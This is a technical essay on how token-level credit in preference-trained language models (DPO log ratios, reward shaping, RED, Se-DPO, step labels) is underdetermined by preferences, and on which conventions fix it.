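The first two rows use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the last two come from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Q-RM works better as a training signal but ranks whole responses less accurately. Neither result shows which heatmap highlights the right words, because training results depend on how easily an algorithm can learn from the values, and ranking accuracy depends only on how the values combine over a response. Q-RM's training loss also uses only the average score over each response. Adding the change in a potential that is zero on the prompt to every token's score leaves all these averages the same, so preferences don't determine Q-RM's token values,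 just as they don't determine the credits in a sum.

Researchers tend to judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the words they consider important. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a question about reordering numbers to compare DPO with a variant called DPO-BMC, and prefers the variant because it gives more credit to tokens such as "descending order". The two models rank whole responses about equally well, getting 73.6% and 72.2% of held-out pairs right. The comparison may well favour the better model, but only a reader who already knows which words matter can check a heatmap this way, and that reader doesn't need it.

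### Two tokens after the same prefix

Some of these problems disappear if one compares two possible next tokens, a and b, after the same prefix s:

ℓ(s, a) − ℓ(s, b) = U(sa) − U(sb)

Subtracting the score of token b from the score of token a at the same position removes the effect of how well the response was expected to turn out before that token. The prompt's difficulty and the choice of neutral point therefore don't affect the result, which is β times the change that training made to the log odds of a against b. We can calculate this for any pair of tokens, including tokens that don't appear in any text, because the models before and after training both give a probability to every vocabulary entry at every step.

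The first edit in the salary example allows this comparison because "38" and "250" both follow "was offered". The second edit doesn't, because "entry" follows an offer of 38k in the accurate summary, while "management" follows an offer of 250k in the altered one. A fair comparison of the job descriptions would change the job but keep the salary the same.

Comparing two positions in a text is much less safe. Each token's log ratio measures a change from the reference model's probability at that position, and the reference model may leave much more room for improvement at one position than at another. This is why A and C could swap places in the earlier example when only the reference model changed.

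Even when two tokens follow the same prefix, the comparison of their credit depends on what the reference model would write after them. With the three reference models in that example, the advantage of A over B was 0.69, 1.03 and 0.18, although the raters' preferences were the same each time. The sign can also change. Suppose AC has a total credit of 1.39, AD has −1.39 and both responses that begin with B have zero. A is ahead of B by 0.75 if the reference model writes C after A half of the time, but behind by 0.47 if it writes C only 10% of the time. The comparison is independent of the reference model only when both tokens end the response.

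One also has to assume that the trained model's probabilities for both tokens reflect the raters' choices. But the raters may never have seen a summary with a salary of 250k, in which case the model's low value for "250" is an extrapolation from other comparisons.

In the table, "conditional" means that the reading holds if the stated assumptions do.

| Reading of the heatmap | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
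| "Training made this token less likely here." | Supported | This is the definition of a negative log ratio, and anyone with both models can check it. |
| "The model's own outlook for the response fell at this token." | Supported | It holds exactly for any two models, if the reference model writes the continuations. |
| "The outlook fell by the raters' standards." | Conditional | The model's scores must match the raters' choices, including on text that they never compared. |
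| "This phrase as a whole lowered the outlook." | Conditional | It needs the same match with the raters, but adding up the tokens reduces noise. |
| "After this prefix, one token was a better choice than another." | Conditional | The answer can depend on β, on the reference model's continuations and on unrated text. |
| "Raters would prefer the response with the higher total." | Conditional | Both responses must answer the same prompt, and the models above ranked roughly a quarter of held-out pairs wrongly. |
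| "The raters objected to this word." | Unsupported | Blame falls where a bad outcome becomes predictable, which may be before or after the wrong word. |
| "Tokens above zero are good and tokens below zero are bad." | Unsupported | The average sign depends on which model wrote the text. |
| "This colourless token did not matter." | Unsupported | A token that the reference model was sure to write gets almost no credit, however important it is. |
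| "This word mattered more than that one, further on." | Unsupported | A different reference model can reverse the order without any change in the preferences. |
| "This answer has stronger colours than the answer to another prompt, so it is better or worse." | Unsupported | The colours depend on how well the reference model already answered each prompt. |

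## Which conventions fix the token values, and what does each one change?

To give every token one definite value, someone has to decide how to score unfinished text. Suppose the whole total credit of a response sits on its last token, and shape this split with a potential W. Every earlier token then gets W after it minus W before it, and the last token gets R(x, y) minus W before it. If we also write W for the total credit of a finished response, one formula covers all the tokens:

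credit of yₜ = W(sₜ₊₁) − W(sₜ)

W is a running score of the text. At a finished response, W is the total credit, which the preferences determine up to a constant for the prompt. At unfinished prefixes, W can have any value. Every split that fits the preferences can be written as such a running score, because each is a shaping of the last-token split. A convention sets the value of W at unfinished prefixes.

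### Last token, log ratio and average outcome

The simplest rule sets W to zero at every unfinished prefix, which leaves all the credit on the last token, as in the usual training procedure. It requires only the total. Zhong and colleagues point out that common open-source versions of PPO still apply a per-token penalty for departing from the reference model. The learner therefore receives this penalty at each token but the judgment of the response only at the last one.

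For the log ratio, W is the outlook U, the exponential average of the totals that the reference model's continuations would reach. Computing the log ratio requires only two models and no sampling, but the result depends on the reference model and β.

One can also use the plain average of those totals. A token's credit is then the change in the mean outcome, which is the value the log ratio approached for very large β (0.275 for A and 0.549 for C after A). These values don't depend on β and are easy to explain ("the average result rose by 0.275 when the model wrote A"). However, computing them requires a scorer for complete responses and many sampled continuations from every prefix, and they still depend on the model that writes the continuations.

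### No credit for ending the response

Another rule is that ending a response never earns or costs anything. Let e be the end marker, and take any split r that fits the preferences. After shaping with a potential Φ, the credit of e at prefix s is r(s, e) + Φ(se) − Φ(s). The response se is finished, so Φ(se) is zero, and the end marker gets no credit exactly when

Φ(s) = r(s, e)

There is one such equation for each unfinished prefix, so only one split satisfies the rule. Any other token a gets

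r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + r(sa, e) − r(s, e)

Write R(se) for the total credit of the response that stops right after s. Adding and subtracting the credit of the tokens in s turns the right-hand side into

r′(s, a) = R(sae) − R(se)

So a token's credit is the score of the response that ends right after it minus the score of the response that ends right before it. Neither β nor the reference model appears in this difference. Both are complete responses to the same prompt, so raters' choices can determine the difference. One can also calculate it from a DPO model without sampling, as ℓ(s, a) + ℓ(sa, e) − ℓ(s, e).

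But the values can look strange. In the atmosphere example, suppose raters dislike answers that break off mid-sentence and give a total of 0.5 to an answer that stops after "oxygen".

| Token | Total if the response stops here | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| "oxygen." | 0.5 | not shown |
| "The" | −1 | −1.5 |
| "third", "most", "is" | −1 | 0 |
| "carbon" | −1 | 0 |
| "dioxide." | 0 | +1 |
| "argon.", in the other response | 1.39 | +2.39 |

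The harmless "The" gets the worst value in the text, and the word that completes a false statement gets a positive one. Summing over whole sentences gives more sensible results, since the false sentence lowered the total by 0.5 and the true one would have raised it by 0.89. The rule works well for units after which a writer could reasonably stop, but inside a sentence it mostly measures how much raters dislike fragments. For a DPO model, it also relies on end-marker probabilities in places where almost no training text ends.

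Economists who infer payoffs from sequences of decisions have long used a rule of this kind. In a typical model, a firm decides every month whether to keep or replace an old engine, and the data record only its choices. Many payoff functions explain the same choices, so the economist sets the payoff of one action, the anchor action, to zero in every state. Ending the response is a convenient anchor for text because it is always possible and nothing follows it. If the anchor were the word "the", the running score of a prefix would be the score of that text followed by "the" repeated up to the length limit.

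### Prefix scores from a reward model

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes the running score directly from a reward model. It reads the model's output after every token instead of only at the end, and credits each token with the change since the previous one. One pass over the finished text gives all the values, without extra training. In the paper's example, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the response is "Yes" followed by a sentence that repeats the claim. The whole response scores 0.8, and "Yes" gets the largest share.

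The credits add up to the score of the response minus the score of the prompt alone. Li and colleagues correctly conclude that the best policy stays the same. They worry that their credits violate the Markov property, which requires a reward to depend only on the current state, because the formula uses two successive prefixes. This is not a problem for text, since every prefix contains the one before it.

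RED gives the same values as the rule about ending if the reward model scores each prefix as it would score the same text followed by an end marker. This is not guaranteed, because developers usually train reward models on complete responses, which leaves the scores of unfinished text arbitrary, as Rashid and colleagues proved. RED also gives the end marker the difference between the final score and the last prefix score, and this difference need not be zero.

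One could also train the reward model on partial responses. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model's scores for partial and complete responses consistent. Training for consistency alone could damage the model's understanding of meaning, so the researchers kept only the pairs of partial responses on which the consistency requirement agreed with a second reward model. They also note that short prefixes are harder to judge, so the credits of early tokens are probably the least reliable.

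### Prefix consistency

*Reward Alignment Optimization* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from a reward model to set an exact target probability for each response, then trains the language model towards those targets. According to the abstract, this prevents the fall in the probability of preferred responses that DPO can cause. The method relies on "prefix consistency", a principle that links the normalising constants of prompts that share a prefix.

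A link of this kind follows from the log-ratio convention. Treat a prefix s as a prompt in its own right, and suppose that the reward model scores a text the same way wherever the prompt ends and the response begins. The normalising constant Z(s) is then the average of exp(R / β) over the reference model's continuations of s, so β log Z(s) is the outlook U(s). Splitting the average by the next token gives

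Z(s) = sum over next tokens a of q(a | s) · Z(sa)

In the four-response example with β equal to 1, Z is 1.5 at the prompt, the average of its values after A (2) and after B (1).

On this reading, prefix consistency leads to the same token values as the log ratio. It also assumes that a text has the same score wherever the prompt ends, so a method can use scores across prompts as well as within them. Preferences between answers to a single prompt cannot test that assumption.

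### Canonical forms for comparing rewards

Reinforcement learning researchers often want to know whether two reward functions differ by more than shaping. They convert each function to a canonical form, which is the same for all shapings of a reward, and then measure the distance between the two forms. The best-known methods are EPIC (2020), by Adam Gleave and colleagues, DARD (2022), by Blake Wulfe and colleagues, and STARC (2023), by Joar Skalse and colleagues.

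EPIC uses the average reward of random steps out of a state as the potential. It draws the destinations of these steps independently of the starting state. This is a poor fit for text because it requires credit for steps that don't exist, such as one from "The third most is" to the opening of an unrelated letter. DARD draws destinations from nearby reachable states, but its formula also includes steps between successors of two different states. In a text tree, most of these would jump from one branch to another.

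STARC is a general recipe that allows many canonical forms. One form adds the value of the next state to the reward and subtracts the value of the current state, with both values computed under a fixed policy. If that policy is the reference model and there is no discount, the result equals the change in the mean outcome. Another form picks the shaping that makes the token values smallest in overall magnitude. If we minimise the sum of squares over the six credits in the four-response example, A gets 0.18, B −0.18, C after A 0.64, D after A −0.46, and either token after B −0.09. This form counts every branch equally, however improbable, so with a real vocabulary nonsense continuations would determine most of the result.

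Canonical forms could make heatmaps comparable, though they don't identify the true credit. Two DPO models with different reference models can assign the same total to every response but different log ratios to its tokens. Converting both to the change in the mean outcome, with the same model writing the continuations, would remove this difference, and any remaining difference would come from the totals.

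| Convention | Running score of an unfinished text | What it needs | What the values depend on besides the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All credit on the last token | Zero | A score for the response | Nothing |
| Log ratio | Exponential average of the totals of its continuations | The trained and the reference model | Reference model and β |
| Change in the mean outcome | Plain average of the same totals | A scorer and many sampled continuations | The model that writes the continuations |
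| No credit for ending | Total credit of the response that stops there | Scores for texts that stop anywhere | Nothing, but the totals of cut-off texts matter |
| RED | The reward model's output at that point | One pass of a reward model | The reward model's habits on unfinished text |
| Smallest values | Whatever minimises the sum of squares | Credits for the whole tree | Which texts count, and how much |

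### Rules that are not shaping

Under shaping, a token's credit depends only on the token and its prefix, and the totals of all responses to a prompt change by the same amount. Many published rules for token values are not based on a running score, and they break one or both of these conditions.

A hindsight split divides the score of a finished response into shares for its tokens. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, writes several such rules in one form. Each token gets a non-negative importance number, which is divided by the sum over the response so that the shares add up to one. One of these importance numbers is the absolute log ratio. With it, A in the four-response example has a share of 0.42 in AC and 0.29 in AD, although both responses are identical up to and including A.

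If we multiply the shares by the total credit, the resulting token values add up to the total and the predicted preferences stay the same. But the token values now depend on the level of the totals for that prompt, which the preferences do not determine. AD has a total of zero, so A and D both get zero. Adding 1 to all four totals changes no predicted choice, but A then gets 0.29 and D gets 0.71. Subtracting 1 instead gives them −0.29 and −0.71.

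Hindsight splits can also mislead a learning algorithm that uses them as rewards. Such algorithms usually adjust a token's probability using only the rewards from that token onwards, on the assumption that the token cannot affect earlier rewards. In a hindsight split, a later token can change the rewards of earlier ones. With equal shares, AC's total of 1.10 gives 0.55 to A and 0.55 to C, while AD gives zero to both. The rewards used to choose between C and D therefore differ by 0.55 instead of 1.10. With β equal to 1 and the even-handed reference model, the learner would end up choosing C after A 63% of the time, while the best model does so 75% of the time.

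The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the most principled hindsight split. It treats the parts of a response as players and credits each part with the average amount it raises the score, taken over all orders in which the parts could be added. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a method called SCAR that estimates these values by sampling, and suggests it as a "gold-standard reference" for methods that need less computation. The survey calls the Shapley value the only method whose credits add up to the total, treat equal contributors equally and give nothing to parts that contribute nothing, but Shapley's uniqueness theorem also requires that the credits for the sum of two games equal the sums of the credits for each game.

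Even then, the value is unique only if every subset of the parts has a score. Suppose A alone, C alone and the empty text all score zero, and AC scores 1.10. The Shapley value gives A and C 0.55 each. The rule about ending uses only the order the text was written in, so it gives A nothing and C 1.10. Averaging over the other orders requires scoring texts with earlier words missing, which raters rarely see.

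Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide the score among sentences first in *S2T-RLHF*. They call it "ill-posed" to derive token rewards directly from one score for a response, since people judge claims and sentences. They rewrite each sentence in several ways, measure how the reward model's score changes, and use a bargaining formula to turn these changes into shares. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, and clipping limits how far the token values can stray. This may well make training more stable, as they intend, but all the shares are positive, so a false sentence in an answer with a positive score still gets positive credit.

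Standardising the values within a response does more harm. It replaces each value with its z-score, which is the value minus the response's average, divided by the standard deviation. The z-scores of a response always add up to zero, so all responses have equal totals and the totals no longer reflect the preference. For example, the log ratios of AC are 0.288 and 0.405, and those of BD are −0.405 and 0, but both pairs become −1 and +1. A heatmap of z-scores therefore gives the same colours to AC, the best response, and BD, which loses to it three times out of four.

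Subtracting an average at each prefix also changes the preferences. If all the credit is on C after A, the average credit of the possible next tokens, counted equally, is 0.55, so subtracting it leaves C with 0.55 and D with −0.55. AC then beats BC 63% of the time instead of 75%, and AD beats BC 37% of the time instead of 50%. Shaping avoids this because it adds back at one token whatever it subtracts at another. Subtracting the average changes nothing when the average is already zero at every prefix, as it is when credit is the change in the mean outcome and the same model is used for both the mean and the average.

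Both operations can be useful inside a training algorithm. The method in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* estimates how the reward would respond to each candidate token, subtracts the average over the candidates, and standardises the resulting scores within the response. It then converts them into positive weights that average one and multiplies these by the response's advantage, which is its score relative to other responses to the same prompt. The advantage determines whether training favours the response as a whole, so standardising the token scores doesn't erase that information. But the weights are not credits, because they only set how strongly training adjusts each token. If the advantage is negative, training pushes down the probability of every token in the response.

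### Which uses depend on the convention

Every convention leads to the same best model, but at different speeds. After a prefix s, the remaining credits of a response add up to R − W(s). If W(s) is close to the average result from s, this sum is positive when the continuation was better than expected and negative when it was worse. For instance, a learner that draws D after A gets a reward of −0.55 if each token is credited with the change in the mean outcome, but zero under the last-token convention, where it has to learn separately that zero is worse than expected.

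The experiments partly fit this explanation. Zhong and colleagues report that PPO with log ratios as token rewards matched ordinary PPO with an eighth of the data. Li and colleagues compared RED with ordinary PPO by having GPT-4 judge each trained model against the model before training. The percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons in each case.

| Task and starting model | PPO, won / lost | PPO with RED, won / lost |
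|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 33.5 / 31.5 | 59.5 / 20.5 |
| Questions, LLaMA 3 | 38.0 / 25.5 | 44.5 / 31.5 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 28.5 / 22.0 | 33.5 / 28.5 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 56.5 / 41.5 | 65.5 / 32.5 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 3 | 79.0 / 19.5 | 78.5 / 21.5 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 61.5 / 30.5 | 67.0 / 23.0 |

RED clearly helps the oldest model. On questions, it raises the win and loss rates of the two newer models by about the same amount.

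In another test, they added random noise with the same spread as the credits to the credit of every token except the last, then subtracted the sum of the noise from the last token's credit. This is shaping with a random potential. Training with the noisy credits still beat ordinary PPO, so good training results don't show that the credits are on the right tokens.

With discounting, the convention affects even the final result. Many reinforcement learning programs use a discount slightly below one. At 0.99 per token, a reward on the 500th token counts for less than 1% of its value when the learner evaluates the first token, while credit spread over the text loses much less. Differences in potential also no longer cancel when summed. Ng, Harada and Russell's original formula multiplies the potential after the step by the discount factor, which preserves discounted sums but changes the plain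 sums that predict preferences. Li and colleagues compute RED's total without a discount, and their argument that the best policy stays the same depends on there being none.

The same problem affects search programs that discard unfinished texts. Beam search keeps the partial texts with the highest running totals. If the last token gets all the credit, these totals are all zero and the search cannot rank the partial texts. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* proposes such a search for group statements. It sets each participant's reward for a token to β times the token's log probability under that participant's language model, and looks for the statement with the highest total for the least satisfied participant. A different convention could leave the ranking of finished statements unchanged and still cause the search to discard the best one before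 it is finished.

Scoring a response by its lowest token or step value also depends on the convention. Yuan and colleagues used this rule to pick mathematical solutions. AD and BC have equal totals, and raters prefer neither, but the lowest log ratio is −0.693 in AD and −0.405 in BC, so the rule picks BC. If we instead use the split in which A is a poor opening, with a credit of −1.10, the lowest value in AC is −1.10 and the rule picks BD over AC, although raters prefer AC three times out of four. The rule makes more sense when the step values come from people who labelled each step, since one wrong step can make a proof invalid.

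Methods that weight tokens differently have the same problem. Suppose we count the second token twice. With log ratios, AD's total becomes 0.288 − 1.386 = −1.099, and BC's stays at −0.405. The gap is log 2, so the Bradley-Terry model now predicts that raters choose AD over BC one time in three. The table shows what happens to this tie between AD and BC in each use, under four splits that fit the preferences equally well.

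| Split | Credits in AD | Credits in BC | AD's lead with a discount of 0.9 | Lowest value, AD / BC | AD preferred if the second token counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last token | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 50% |
| Log ratio | 0.288, −0.693 | −0.405, 0 | +0.069 | −0.693 / −0.405 | 33% |
| Change in the mean outcome | 0.275, −0.549 | −0.275, 0 | +0.055 | −0.549 / −0.275 | 37% |
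| A as a poor opening | −1.099, 1.099 | 0, 0 | −0.110 | −1.099 / 0 | 75% |

### Se-DPO, a method that weights tokens by their log ratios

Zhao and colleagues use this kind of weighting in Se-DPO. They call the weights "token credit", but a weight is always positive and only determines how much a token's log ratio counts in the DPO loss. Training uses plain DPO for about the first 4% of steps. After that, each step computes two numbers for every token in both responses: the size of its log ratio, and the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, which measures how uncertain that model was. A small network turns the two numbers into a weight, and Se-DPO rescales the weights to average one in each response. The loss is the usual DPO loss with each log ratio multiplied by its weight. The small network and the language model train together, which took 7% more time than DPO in the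 one case they measured.

They justify the weights with a proposition that assumes each log ratio is a true token reward plus independent noise. For a given amount of signal, the weighted sum is then least noisy if each token's weight is proportional to the size of its true reward divided by the variance of its noise. But the preferences don't determine a true token reward. D after A has a value of −0.693 in one split that fits the preferences and zero in another, so this formula could give it a large weight or none.

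Zhao and colleagues write that the token rewards are not unique under shaping and that Se-DPO "does not claim invariance" to the choice of split. Se-DPO uses the log ratio as its "canonical" split, which anyone with the same two models can reproduce. That is a fair defence of using a convention, and they say their experiments support this particular one.

One weak point in the derivation of the Se-DPO loss is that the token's weight multiplies the log ratio, although by the paper's own definitions the weight ought to divide it. The derivation starts from a penalty for departing from the reference model. The penalty's strength βₜ can vary from token to token, and the weight is defined as β / βₜ, so a token with half the usual penalty has a weight of 2. The formula for the best model then contains βₜ log(p / q), which is half the usual term for that token, but the Se-DPO loss doubles the log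 ratio.

The derivation's other weak point is its constants. It finds the best probabilities at each position separately, which leaves one normalising constant per prefix. The preferred and rejected responses have different prefixes once they diverge, so these constants don't cancel as the prompt's constant does in DPO. Zhao and colleagues say so in a footnote and call their loss an approximation. In the main text, they argue that the constants don't affect the relative contributions of tokens within a response. This is true of two candidate tokens after the same prefix, but tokens at different positions have different constants.

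The constants would cancel if the derivation included the value of what follows each token. For example, with βₜ = 1 for the first token and 0.5 for the second, the best model for the four responses writes A with probability 0.69 and then C with probability 0.9. Multiplying each log(p / q) by its own βₜ gives AC a total of 0.62 and each of the others −0.48, so the gap is 1.10, as it should be. This works whenever βₜ depends only on the prefix. The argument doesn't cover the weights in Se-DPO, because they also depend on the token itself and, through the rescaling, on the rest of the response.

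Much of the paper concerns how token values drift during training. In a plain DPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, only 56% of the tokens with the largest log ratios early on were still among the largest at the end. In a separate run, 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by Se-DPO's learned weights at the start were still in the top fifth at the end, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The weights are updated throughout because of the drift. The table compares the results with plain DPO. The reward models ArmoRM and PairRM, not people, chose the preferred responses in the training data.

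| Model and source of preferences | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, DPO / Se-DPO | Arena-Hard win rate, DPO / Se-DPO | MT-Bench score, DPO / Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 50.6 | 36.2 / 43.3 | 8.2 / 6.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 47.2 | 30.4 / 42.6 | 8.0 / 7.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 34.2 | 23.2 / 28.8 | 7.9 / 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 44.4 | 26.4 / 29.6 | 8.0 / 7.9 |

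The win rates improve in all four settings, and longer answers explain only part of the gain. In the first setting, answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 21% longer, but the length-adjusted win rate still rose from 38.2% to 47.4%. The larger model's MT-Bench scores fell substantially. For the PairRM version, Zhao and colleagues trace the low average to mathematics (3.9 out of 10), reasoning (4.5) and coding (4.6), compared with 9.6 for writing. They don't break down the scores this way for plain DPO.

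The gains were smaller for the two small models, which Zhao and colleagues trained with LoRA, a technique that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. Lafuente-Mercado argues that a possible reason is that LoRA keeps a model so close to its reference that the log ratios become small and nearly uniform. Rescaling them within a response then gives either almost equal weights or large weights on a few arbitrary tokens. He proposes replacing the log ratios with a measure of how much the add-on changes the network's internal state at each token. In his seven training runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this measure did about as well as the alternatives.

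To show that the weights need updating, Zhao and colleagues tested a version that computes them once at the end of the initial phase and then freezes them. It improved on DPO by only about half a point on AlpacaEval 2. But a log ratio after 4% of training is mostly noise, so this result doesn't rule out fixed weights from a finished model, which Yang and colleagues used to select tokens. The other variants used only the log ratios, only the entropy, or a fixed formula for combining them. All of these variants start from the same split of the total, so comparing them can show that weighting by log ratios helps, but not that another convention would do worse. Testing another convention would take little compute, since the values under the rule about ending need only three log ratios per token.

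## Would finer-grained feedback settle the token values?

Choosing one set of token values by convention gives no evidence that the set is right, so only another kind of data could settle the values. In the example with four responses, perfect knowledge of the raters' choices leaves three potentials undetermined, those at the prompt, after A and after B. For each kind of feedback, we can ask which of these it determines.

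### Ratings of whole responses

Suppose raters score each response on a fixed scale, and the score equals the total credit. Shaping changes every total by −Φ(x), so Φ(x) must be zero. The potentials after A and after B don't affect any total, so the scores don't constrain them, and A can still be neutral, good or bad.

Richemond and colleagues prove a matching result for the log ratios of whole responses. If the ratings cover exactly the responses that the reference model can write, only one model and one constant per prompt fit them perfectly. The constant is the soft value of the prompt, and adding it to the log ratios makes answers to different prompts comparable. In the example with an easy and a hard question, the right answers had log ratios of 0.08 and 1.12. Adding each prompt's constant brings both to log 4.

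Yuan and colleagues train one version of their model without a constant for each prompt, fitting the log ratio of a solution directly to a label of correct or incorrect. But the log ratio averages zero or less over text from the reference model. So if the reference model always answers a question correctly, the log ratios of its solutions can't all be positive, even though all the solutions are labeled correct.

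Raters could also choose between gambles, such as between AD for certain and an even chance of AC or BD. Skalse and colleagues prove that such choices determine the credits up to shaping and a positive scale factor. Even raters who never err would then reveal the relative sizes of the totals, but still nothing about how each total is split among the tokens.

Combining several kinds of data helps only if they are ambiguous in different ways, and Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds are ambiguous in similar ways. For example, adding a skilled writer's responses to the preferences would not constrain the potential after A any further.

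### Comparisons of fragments

A fragment is a run of consecutive tokens, which a rater sees together with the text before it. Suppose raters judge the tokens in a fragment by themselves, ignoring where the text is going, and may also compare a fragment with an empty one, whose credit is zero. The probability P that they prefer token a after prefix s to nothing is then σ(r(s, a)), so

r(s, a) = log( P / (1 − P) )

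In the first table of the four responses, A had a credit of 0, 1.10 or −1.10, depending on the account. Raters would then prefer A to an empty fragment 50%, 75% or 25% of the time, respectively, so repeating this comparison enough times would show which account is right. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noisy comparisons of all possible fragments determine every reward, except for steps that can never occur.

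They attribute this strong result to the very flexible comparisons it allows. If raters compare single tokens only with each other, adding the same number to every token's credit changes none of their choices. In the four-response example, comparing whole responses doesn't determine that number either, because every response has two tokens. If the responses had different lengths, comparing them would determine it, because the number is added more times in a longer response.

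How much fragment comparisons reveal also depends on noise in the ratings. If raters never err, Skalse and colleagues can guarantee only that the comparisons reveal the sign of each credit and how the credits rank. In some environments, they reveal nothing more.

It is also unclear whether people can judge a token this way. "The third most is carbon" becomes false only when "dioxide" follows, so a reader who blames "carbon" is already thinking about what comes next.

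### When raters look ahead

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that adding up the rewards inside a fragment is a poor model of human judgment. For example, they compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, but not yet hitting it, with a clip of a car that scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. If touching the wall lowers the reward, the clip with the scrape has the lower sum, but most viewers would presumably prefer it.

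They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a fragment falls short of the best possible decisions. Let V*(s) be the highest credit that any continuation of s can still collect. For a fragment that takes the text from s to s′, raters then respond to

credit of the fragment's tokens + V*(s′) − V*(s)

This is shaping again, with V* as the potential. If we start from a different split, V* changes to compensate, as the soft value did in the log ratio. For single tokens, the result is the optimal advantage, which the log ratio approached for β near zero. A gets 0 and B gets −1.10, so raters who judge by regret would choose A over B 75% of the time, whether A's own credit is 0, 1.10 or −1.10. Even if these raters compared every possible pair of fragments, all three free numbers would remain undetermined.

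A rater who judges by regret gives the same answers as one who judges each token by itself and whose credits happen to equal the advantages, so the answers alone don't show which kind of rater gave them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what follows from confusing the two. For text, the confusion should do little harm in training, since shaping leaves the best response unchanged, but it would mislead someone who reads the values as the credit of each token.

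We can't identify the kind of rater from comparisons of whole responses either. Two responses to the same prompt have the same starting point and no reward left to earn at the end, and Knox and colleagues note that both models predict the same choices in this case. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds that the value of the starting point cancels whenever two fragments begin at the same place.

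Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simulated grid world. Regret predicted those preferences better than sums of rewards did, and the agents trained with it tended to perform better. But a grid world is very different from an essay, and the regret model assumes that raters recognise the best decision when they see it. *SP3O* therefore uses a model between regret and summed rewards, which requires less knowledge from the rater. Knox and colleagues also suspect that training raters or changing the interface can influence how they judge. Instructions might therefore get people to ignore what follows a word, but it would be hard to say what they should then judge about a word like "carbon".

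### Sampled continuations

One can have a model finish an incomplete text many times and score the results, instead of asking raters to judge the incomplete text. These continuations are called rollouts, and the share that succeed estimates the value of the prefix under the model that wrote them. Crediting each token with the change in this value follows the mean-outcome convention, so using rollouts this way means choosing one potential.

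Rollouts give new information about how likely the chosen model is to succeed, and they can provide scores for responses that nobody had rated. But each rollout ends in a complete response, so its score is still a total for all the tokens. These totals don't show whether A was good in itself or only made C possible.

Rollouts also take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates. Yuan and colleagues calculate that eight rollouts from each step of a ten-step solution require 80 generated solutions per problem. If the true success rate is 50%, the share of successes among eight rollouts has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 25 points. A step that changes the true success rate by 10 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. Counting a step as good if any rollout succeeds doesn't solve this, because if one continuation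 in ten succeeds, all eight rollouts will fail 43% of the time.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, avoid the extra sampling. They describe token values learned from outcomes alone as "weakly identified". To address this, they train the average log ratio over the tokens so far to predict the final outcome at every prefix. Each solution then serves as one rollout from each of its prefixes.

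Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the target depends on the model that writes the continuations, and they update the scorer as that model changes. Their scores also lack a constant for each prompt, which causes the same problem as in Yuan and colleagues' version. They use the scores to separate promising prefixes from unpromising ones, not as calibrated probabilities.

### Labels for the first wrong step

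Annotators can read a mathematics solution and mark the first wrong step. This measures correctness, not how much a step changes the expected outcome.

Suppose a model must add the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The reference model usually multiplies 20 by 21 and halves the result, and it succeeds 86% of the time overall. When it starts adding the numbers one at a time, it succeeds 50% of the time, because it has many chances to make a mistake. Let β be 1, and let the total credit be log 4 for a right answer and zero for a wrong one.

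| Part of the solution | Success rate before and after | Annotator's label | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add them one at a time." | 86% → 50% | correct | −0.36 |
| The sums from "1 + 2 = 3" to "45 + 10 = 55" | 50% → 75% | correct | +0.26 |
| "55 + 11 = 67" | 75% → 2% | first error | −1.12 |
| The rest, ending in a wrong answer | 2% → 0% | none | −0.06 |

The decision to add one at a time contains no error, and a careful writer could finish from there. It still gets a negative log ratio because it makes the reference model less likely to succeed. An annotator would be wrong to mark it as an error, and so would anyone who took the log ratio as a sign that it is false.

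Step labels can split the credit among steps if we assume that a solution is good exactly when all its steps are right. The running score is then 1 until the first error and 0 afterwards, so the first wrong step gets all the blame. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses this assumption and final answers alone to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The assumption fails when a flawed solution reaches the right answer, because the running score ends at 0 while the total score is 1. The paper treats such cases as noise in the labels.

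Step labels are harder to define outside mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a set of human labels for the steps taken by models that use tools, needs a "neutral" label for exploratory steps that neither help nor contain an error. The models tested on it often failed to tell neutral steps from wrong ones.

### Training with and without step labels

Yuan and colleagues tested whether step labels improve a model trained on outcomes. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems and checked only the final answers. They then trained a DPO model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. As in their work on the reference model, the test was to choose among solutions to 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, judging each by its weakest step. Three models each wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to every problem.

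Without selection, the three generating models solved 39.1% of the problems on average. Choosing with the outcome-trained model raised this to 50.4%. After Yuan and colleagues trained that model further on step labels, the average was 50.1%. (Their table prints these last two averages as 49.3 and 49.2, which don't match its own entries.) A separate model trained only on step labels reached 47.8%.

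The step labels came from rollouts, so the experiment did not test whether human judgments of correctness would help. Yuan and colleagues warn against concluding that step labels are useless, since their labels were noisy and another training method might use them better. The loss they print for this stage also contains the absolute value of a step's score, which would push the scores of wrong steps towards zero instead of below it, though this may be a misprint.

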